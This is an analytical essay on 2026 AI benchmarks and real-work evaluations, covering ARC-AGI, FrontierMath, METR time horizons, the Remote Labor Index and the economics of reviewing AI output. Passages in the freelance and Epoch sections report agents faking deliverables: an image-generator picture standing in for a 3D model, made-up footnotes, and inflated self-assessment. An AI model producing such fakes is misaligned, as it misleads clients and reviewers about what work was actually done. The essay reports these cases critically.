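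Many customers have used lower prices to buy better AI. On OpenRouter, the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025, while the median score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demirer and colleagues also found that most usage was still of models well below the best available. Programmers paid for fairly strong models, while people who wanted translations mostly used weaker, cheaper ones.

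If suppliers can build enough chips and power stations, AI could become extremely cheap even as people spend more on it, as happened with light. While the price of light in the United Kingdom fell 3,000-fold, Fouquet and Pearson estimate that use per person rose 6,500-fold, so each person spent about twice as much on it. Average income rose 15-fold over the same period, which explains part of the increase.

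## Tests on problems the models have not seen

AI could become cheap and interchangeable and still be good only at the kinds of problems it was trained on. To find out whether it can do more, researchers give models problems that should be new to them. A high score may mean that the model can generalise, an ability that Chollet, Sutskever and Marcus find lacking. But the developer may have trained the model on thousands of similar problems, or the model may have tried many answers and kept one that passed a check. The best models now get nearly full marks on several of these tests, so it matters which explanation is right.

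### The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 as a harder version of Chollet's original puzzles. The solver still has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid, but the rules now involve more steps. A task might show grey shapes with one, two or three holes, and a key in the corner that gives a colour for each number of holes. The solver has to work out that the corner is a key and that each shape takes the colour for its number of holes, then apply that rule to a new grid, where the key's colours may differ.

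The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report that also covers the two earlier tests, puts the average time people need at about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the original puzzles. The foundation tried the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that people could solve every one, though not necessarily that any one person could solve them all.

In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored about 3%. The best entry in that year's competition, which limited the computing power entrants could use, scored 24%. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5%.

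ARC Prize keeps the tasks it uses for scoring private, but it suspects that practice explains part of the rise in scores. A model can invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. Millions of such puzzles would cover most of the rules a designer is likely to think of. While solving one task, Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC tasks use this colour code, but the prompt gave no colours and didn't mention ARC. The model had almost certainly seen a lot of ARC data, though this doesn't show how much the data helped.

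### The ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and a model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to discover what the keys do, what counts as winning and how the patrols move, and then plan a route. In later levels, the player has to combine lessons from earlier ones.

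The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys or flowers. They also tried to make each game unlike the rest. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

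The score depends on how many actions a player takes, because a player who understands a game quickly wastes few moves. For each level:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and a is the number the AI needed. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and the credit for beating the human figure is limited. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level has five times the weight of the first. Suppose a model matches the human figure on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%.

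At launch, ARC Prize set h from the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. It soon switched to an easier standard, roughly the median of the players who finished the level. Under the new rule, the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The next releases did not improve on this. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose very fast. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with the two September scores in its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

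| Month in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Harness for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.9% | OpenAI's settings |
| November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% | Not stated |
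| November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.0% | Not stated |

ARC Prize lists one score per model, and its score for GPT-6 matches the run with OpenAI's settings. The November scores of the leading models may therefore come from similar settings, so they can't be read as a rise from 62.7%.

Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, solves four-fifths of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and almost none of the games. This supports the suspicion that a model can become good at the puzzles without becoming good at unfamiliar problems in general. However, the games also require exploration and memory, so a model that reasons well about puzzles could still fail at them.

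### What the harness changed

A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after each move, except for any notes it chose to write down. With OpenAI's settings, the software preserves that reasoning and, when the record becomes too long, replaces older parts with a summary, a step developers call compaction.

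OpenAI had already tried these settings on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's settings and on the standard harness, using its semi-private games, which it does not publish but runs through the developers' own services. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with OpenAI's settings Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score on the standard harness. TNW also warns against a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

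The 37-point gap between Astra's two best scores shows that much of its difficulty lay in keeping track of what it had learned. Whether the higher score is fair depends on what the test is for. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the launch, lists memory among the abilities the games would require, so OpenAI's software supplies part of what the organisers meant to test. But a person playing a game doesn't have to write down every thought to remember it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

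Chollet's distinction is sensible. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. One harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The success came from human advice about a particular kind of game. OpenAI's settings contain no such advice and helped across the whole set.

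This supports the engineering claim, because changing two software settings removed what had looked like a serious lack of ability. But it is only a small step toward the continual learning that Sutskever and Sutton want. A game takes most people a few minutes, and the result does not show that summaries of past reasoning would be enough for a job that takes months to learn.

### How much is practice?

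Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models after the games' format became public, and they could have trained on games of the same type. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 result with its score on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

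The evidence for generalisation is stronger for Astra. With OpenAI's settings, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote compact notes on each game's rules in a shorthand it invented as it went. In a separate test with programming tools, it wrote a maze solver for the patrol game, added code for the moving guards, and checked the program's predictions against what happened on screen. A model that had only memorised solutions would not have needed to do this, and the private games are deliberately different from the public ones.

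Large-scale trial and error in the game itself can't explain the result, since every wasted move lowers the score. But thinking doesn't lower the score, so once a model has worked out the rules, it can try out long sequences of moves in its reasoning and play only the best. The score therefore reflects how much experience a player needs to understand a game, and is a poor measure of how much computation it uses.

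Chollet's definition of intelligence also counts prior knowledge against a learner. Astra's efficiency is less impressive by that definition, because its training covered far more than any player has read or played. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models merely repeat their training. They can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world from few attempts, at least when it resembles a puzzle game.

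They don't yet do this cheaply. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they finished. The price may well fall, as it did for the original ARC puzzles. A higher reasoning setting can also cost less. On the standard harness, Astra's maximum setting cost about $26,000, while its medium setting cost about $48,000 and scored much lower.

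### Mathematics with known answers

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems. Specialists wrote the problems, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 when the tier appeared in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the new model's score as 97.6%. QbitAI reports that Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

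The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected set of 43 problems, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The errors made the early scores somewhat too low, but they explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a perfect solver would have scored almost 60%.

OpenAI paid for the creation of much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's own results. But in its announcement, OpenAI also reported a score of 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, made by Anthropic, which apparently had no such access. The models' abilities have almost certainly improved a great deal, whatever the exact score.

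A high score on Tier 4 doesn't guarantee a high score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 on Tier 4, 83.0% to 73.2%, but Opus 5 did nearly four times as well on ARC-AGI-3 in July. Tier 4 also checks only the final answer, so a model can sometimes get the right number by spotting a pattern, without being able to prove it.

### Open mathematical problems

A model can't have seen the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. In FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems, AI solved two within a fixed budget. This is far below the 97.6% on Tier 4, but the figures aren't directly comparable because some specialist already knew a solution to each Tier 4 problem, while some open problems may be beyond any existing method.

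OpenAI claimed a more dramatic result in September 2026, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI, a smooth flow can "blow up" when an outside force acts on the fluid, meaning that some quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Readers can't calculate a success rate from these results without knowing how many problems the model attempted, and OpenAI could choose which results to publish. FrontierMath Erdős covers fewer problems, but it better measures how models perform when somebody else picks the problems and sets the budget.

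The prime-number results in OpenAI's Astra announcement are easier to compare with earlier work. Mathematicians suspect that infinitely many pairs of primes are only 2 apart, as 11 and 13 are. For more than a decade, they could prove only that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this limit to 240, and OpenAI says Astra helped lower it to 186. The model also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps that had stood for more than 80 years. These would be real advances on well-known questions, though people chose the questions and developed much of the theory around them.

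Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts include a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check that each step follows from earlier ones. A model can make many attempts and keep the one that passes. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, describes a similar loop in the best systems of 2025, which proposed solutions, tested them and revised them until one passed. Google DeepMind has found faster ways of multiplying matrices with such a loop, in which a program scores each candidate. A system like this can find things that no person knew, but it needs good candidates as well as a reliable check, because blind search would almost never find a long proof.

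Anyone can rerun a Lean proof, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI about the logic. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper's title claims. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs may contain errors.

By December 2026, the test scores had better independent support than the largest mathematical claims. ARC Prize ran the private games itself, whereas Genewein and colleagues cite only OpenAI for the Navier–Stokes proof. They describe other recent work more cautiously, mentioning "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi mentions a claimed Lean proof, obtained with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Claims of this size need close checking, and the Clay Mathematics Institute,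 which offers $1 million prizes for the Riemann and Navier–Stokes problems, waits at least two years after publication before it considers an award.

### Which sceptical predictions failed

In 2024 Chollet called language models a dead end on the way to AGI and said that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years. TechRadar's article *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet) repeats this view. It also says that no language model has come close to the target on his benchmark, but ARC Prize's own results now contradict that claim.

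The stronger form of Chollet's prediction failed, at least judging by his own tests. The models that passed them are language models trained further with reinforcement learning, so developers did not have to abandon the approach he called a dead end. His defenders can still say that he was right about the models of the time, which only predicted text. According to the technical report on ARC-AGI-3, models without a reasoning stage still did badly on even the original puzzles in March 2026.

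ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had also wrongly expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games the AI could finish.

Other sceptical claims have not been refuted. The same technical report argues that reasoning models work well only in fields where they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers. The mathematical results fit this description. The games are a partial exception, because they require little outside knowledge and players have to work out the goal, but they still indicate when a level is complete. No result here shows that models would do as well in work where feedback is slow or ambiguous. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it points out that its games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

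### Choosing problems and forming explanations

Deutsch's criterion for AGI was that a system should create new explanations for problems it has chosen itself. The games come closer to testing this than most benchmarks. Astra guesses a rule, predicts what will happen and revises the guess when the prediction fails, which closely resembles Popper's account of learning. A set of rules that accounts for how a strange machine works is also a kind of explanation, so anyone who says no program can produce explanations now has to say why these don't count.

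One possible answer is that the ideas needed to solve the games are too simple. A game designer built each world from objects, shapes and basic physics, and the player only has to find the combination, whereas Einstein had to give up widely shared assumptions about space and time. The mathematical results are better evidence on this point because a hard proof can require a new concept. Mathematicians would have to study the proofs to see whether any contains one.

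The evidence on choosing problems is weaker. ARC-AGI-3 tests what its designers call goal-setting, but the player has to discover a goal that the designers put in each game. Skill at discovering hidden goals doesn't seem to carry over reliably to understanding what people want. ARC Prize reports a score of 100% on the games for the GPT-6.2 family, which includes Astra, the model that thezvi criticised for misjudging what users want. In mathematics, people chose the famous problems long ago. A model would provide much better evidence against Deutsch if it chose a neglected question and convinced mathematicians that it mattered, or if it proposed the kind of conjecture that Hassabis considers harder than a proof.

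Even when a discovery looks new, it can be hard to tell who had the idea. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and says it shared its findings with Claude. Claude may have supplied the explanation for the group's observations, or it may have done little more than develop an idea already in those findings.

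A laboratory test can confirm that an enzyme works, but not who deserves credit for it. To judge that, outsiders would need to compare what the scientists gave the model with what it produced, and find out whether its training data included related work. OpenAI published an abridged record of Astra's reasoning with the prime-number proofs. This helps, but an abridged record can omit a person's suggestion of the approach.

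## Tests and field studies of paid work

Most paid work lacks the clear sign of success that puzzles and proofs have. An employer needs to know how often a model finishes a job to an acceptable standard, and what it costs to check. The evidence seems contradictory at first, because by one measure the best models can do tasks that take a person a week, but by another the highest-scoring model so far fails at five out of six freelance jobs.

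### METR's time horizon

*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes how METR first measured time horizons, mostly with software tasks. METR paid people extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. Models then tried the same tasks with no time limit and a generous allowance of tokens. For each model, METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

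chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and k is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

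Few employers would give an AI a job that it fails half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Its first evaluation of GPT-5 found a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and about 25 minutes at 80%. With those two values, k is about 0.8, and the curve implies a 95% horizon of under four minutes. The 95% figure is an extrapolation, but it shows how much shorter tasks must be when few mistakes are acceptable.

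METR's estimates of the longest horizons are very imprecise. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few were left to establish its upper limit, and its estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. For the same reason, METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

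METR updated its chart on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold a year. Faisal takes these figures from another news report, so they are less reliable than METR's own tables. The new task set includes much longer tasks, but the times people need to complete them are estimates, so a week is only a rough figure.

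Equal multiples of a model's time horizon may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was in this 2-to-30-minute range, so part of the early growth exaggerates how much the models had improved, but the later growth is not inflated in this way.

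Success on METR's tasks may not carry over to a job. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks differ from real work in ways METR acknowledges. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. No task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. Lee adds that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether someone did it well.

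Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites a finding that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A five-hour horizon in programming could correspond to three minutes of clicking through menus. But horizons are growing at about the same rate in both kinds of work, so the finding suggests a delay of some years rather than a permanent barrier.

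In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than METR's chart implies. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extending the chart would predict. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but his data have the advantage of coming from work that people wanted done.

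### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests models on jobs that clients have already paid for. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced it for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index's 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

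Each project has a written brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
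|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three results date from July 2026. Fable 5 still leads the published ranking, which does not include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Allowing only for chance, 38 successes in 240 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 12% to 21%. The low end of that range is more than double the high end of the range for the launch result, so chance does not explain the improvement.

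Part of the increase came from changes to how the agents were run. At launch, each agent could spend at most $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a later set-up that gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor when needed, over 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for revision. This helped because the first agent tended to overrate its own work. All of these changes are engineering, but no one has published how much each added.

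Of the work rejected at launch, 45.6% was of poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and 35.7% was incomplete. Another 17.6% had technical faults, such as corrupt files, and 14.8% was inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed between two views. Some projects failed in more than one way.

Newer models fail less crudely. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier ones, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied a picture of a redesigned bathroom that was attractive enough that a client who looked at nothing else might have paid for the work. But GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was misshapen and lacked surface detail.

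Programs are poor at catching such fakes. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. To detect the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, which requires the same computer skills that the models lack as workers. A developer who used this judge's verdicts as rewards in training would partly be rewarding convincing fakes.

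The RLI results also don't fit the idea of a time horizon, because models were no less successful on projects that took people longer. Models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a bad basis for predicting which other jobs AI will take over.

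Testing different jobs can give very different results. OpenAI's GDPval test uses tasks written by professionals in many occupations, and Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts on it. The same model passed 2.5% of projects on the RLI. The GDPval tasks are tidier and have a clear end point, while many RLI projects require specialised design software. The RLI also leaves out jobs that involve talking to clients, physical work or waiting months for results, such as improving a website's search ranking. It over-represents some skills that models lack and omits others, so 15.8% is not an estimate of how much remote work AI can do.

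### Epoch's test of its own work

Employers can also try the models on tasks from their own offices. Hong (2026) reports one such test by Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Even those two models fell short of the standard for an employee, so the failure can't be explained by testing weak models.

Epoch had tried something similar on a smaller scale in February 2026. A staff member gave AI agents three tasks from the job, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and judged whether the results were good enough to use:

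- Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original, and some features were missing.
- Claude Opus 4.5 had to write a newsletter article from survey data. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, there were still so many small errors that the staff member would have preferred to start again.
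- ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, had to move a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter platform, about two hours of dull work for a person if one includes posting it on Epoch's website. It copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

The staff member found the article easier to do than the website, but expected AI to master the website sooner because developers can score code more easily than prose. In all three cases, the output looked better at first glance than it was. Someone who knew the subject had to find the errors, and the cost of the work includes that person's time.

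Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, has a higher opinion of the same generation of models. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He asked it to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. It used the code of two existing apps to work out how to control the keys, and wrote six playable games at the first attempt.

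Mollick and Epoch can both be right. Mollick's definition deliberately leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. He also gave the model a lot of freedom, since any fun games would have met his request. Epoch needed correct figures, its own style and working footnotes. A model can be brilliant when many different results would be acceptable and still fall short when an organisation needs a particular one. However, Epoch is only one employer, with demanding standards, and work below those standards may still be useful to someone willing to finish it.

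### What an accepted result costs

Whether AI is cheap enough to replace paid work depends partly on whether Ord is right that inference costs will remain a burden. In his reply for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts much of Ord's argument. He agrees that reinforcement learning can make a model capable of tasks it could not have done before with any amount of thinking, and that such tasks often need many steps. But he thinks the expense is temporary. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Denain estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, if the first AI able to rebuild Epoch's economic website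 did so for $50,000, the same job would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

He also cautions that very small models may never be able to do long, varied jobs, however well developers train them, and that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. For both reasons, the price of real work may fall more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

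For an employer, the cost that matters is the cost compared with a person's. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that running a model costs about 3% as much as paying a person for tasks at the model's 50% horizon. On that figure, Ord's burden is small for now, at least in software. But a run is not yet a result that anyone can use. A fuller measure is:

cost per accepted result = (cost of a run + cost of reviewing it) / success rate

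A programming task that would take a person 12 hours at $100 an hour would cost $1,200. If a model run costs 3% of that, it costs $36. If a programmer needs two hours to check each run and half the runs succeed, an accepted result costs (36 + 200) / 0.5, or $472. That is about 39% of the human price, with $72 going to running the model and $400 to checking.

The same calculation gives a poor result for freelance design. Suppose a run costs $60 and an expert, paid $40 an hour, needs an hour to open the files and compare them with the brief. Every row of the table except the last uses Fable 5's success rate on the RLI.

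| Case | Run | Review | Success rate | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 | $40 | 15.8% | $633 |
| Runs become ten times cheaper | $6 | $40 | 15.8% | $291 |
| Runs become free | $0 | $40 | 15.8% | $253 |
| Success rate rises instead | $60 | $40 | 60% | $167 |

The median freelancer charged $200. Under these assumptions, AI would cost more than that even if computing were free, because someone would have to inspect about six attempts for every one worth keeping. Cheaper tokens do not reduce the cost of inspection, so for work like this, whether intelligence becomes cheap depends less on token prices than on whether models become more reliable or someone finds a cheap way to check their output.

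A real client would probably try the AI once and hire a freelancer if it failed. On average, this saves money only if running the AI and reviewing its work costs less than the success rate times the freelancer's price, which is 0.158 × $200, or about $32. A client who knows which jobs suit the model can save much more. Early successes on the RLI were mostly in sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos, advertising images, reports and finding data. If the success rate for such jobs were 70%, the limit would be $140, and a $100 attempt would save money.

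OpenAI's figures for professional work are hard to use in this formula. IBTimes UK notes that Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam was measured with partial credit. A valuation that is 80% complete would get most of the marks, but a client may be unable to use any of it.

### When trying again helps

Dividing by the success rate assumes that a buyer can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 15.8% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one acceptable result 82% of the time. But the RLI figure is an average over projects. A model that always succeeded at 38 projects and always failed at the other 202 would have the same score, and ten attempts would be no better than one. It would be impossible to calculate a cost per accepted result for those 202 projects, because every attempt would fail.

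A model's repeated attempts at a task are probably only partly independent. They are close to independent when failure is due to chance, as when a model chooses a poor approach to a proof but would choose another next time. They are strongly linked when every attempt meets the same obstacle, such as an ambiguous brief, a program the model can't operate or knowledge it lacks. A model that can't learn from its earlier failures will repeat them, which is one way the lack of continual learning may affect paid work.

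OpenAI's own results don't show how much repeated attempts would help. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of finding the right figures in spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly five times out of five. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Astra would have a 91% chance of success on each attempt, and would answer practically every question correctly at least once in five attempts. But Astra may instead reliably answer about five-eighths of the questions and fail at most of the rest every time. Trying again would help a great deal in the first case and very little in the second. The share of questions that Astra answered correctly at least once would help distinguish the two cases.

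Even when the attempts are independent, someone has to recognise the good one. In programming, tests can often do this at almost no cost, which is one reason AI has spread faster there than in design. If the check accepts two or three times as many results as it should, as the RLI's automated judge did, extra attempts also increase the chance of accepting a bad one.

### Where the gain is lost

Programming should therefore be the field where AI raises output most, and developers using it do produce much more code. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues, AI was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it. However, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

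A large gain in coding speed can produce a much smaller gain in releases. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work behind each release, and that the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing what breaks. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8, or 77% of what it was, and the team can release 30% more. Even if coding took no time at all, the increase would be only 56%. The 36% is the value that fits the two findings, and nobody has measured it. The 180% is the top of a range, and some of the extra activity may have been code that no one needed.

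This may change as AI takes over more of the other steps. If models learn to review and test code as well as they write it, the number of releases could rise quickly. But some of the remaining time is spent finding out what customers want and getting colleagues to agree, which faster coding does not speed up. More pull requests can even slow work down for a while, since each one needs a reviewer's attention.

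AI use also shifts some work from the person using it to the people who receive the results. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford University laboratory. In the previous month, 40% had received "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work that they or a colleague had to spend time redoing. A study that counted only the sender's output would have recorded this work as a gain. The organisations estimated the loss at $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people, or $900 per employee, about two-thirds of what American firms spent on AI per employee in 2025. The estimate relies on what people remembered and on models from 2025.

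OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), a study with Upwork of clients' spending on freelancers, finds that demand is shifting between services and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. This suggests that clients are using AI to attempt bigger projects as well as to save money. However, both companies have an interest in that conclusion, and clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to ask for AI. A client who now makes a simple logo in ChatGPT also posts no job, so a count of marketplace jobs misses the work that AI has replaced most completely.

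## AI systems doing AI research

AI research is also paid work, and AI companies now use their own models for much of it. Critics such as Sutskever say that money can't buy the ideas that general ability still needs. But if AI systems can do research, a company could add researchers by buying more chips, and it might get the missing ideas that way. Nobody could schedule a particular discovery, but more spending would bring discoveries sooner, and it would matter less whether the remaining problem is engineering or open science. This would require AI to do the parts of research that produce new ideas, and to add researchers at least as fast as ideas get harder to find.

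### When research could sustain itself

Economists have a simple model of how research effort turns into ideas. For AI, one can write it as:

g = k × S^λ / A^β

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, g is its yearly growth rate, S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and k is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as A rises. If λ and β are both 1, a field that has doubled A needs twice as many researchers to keep g the same.

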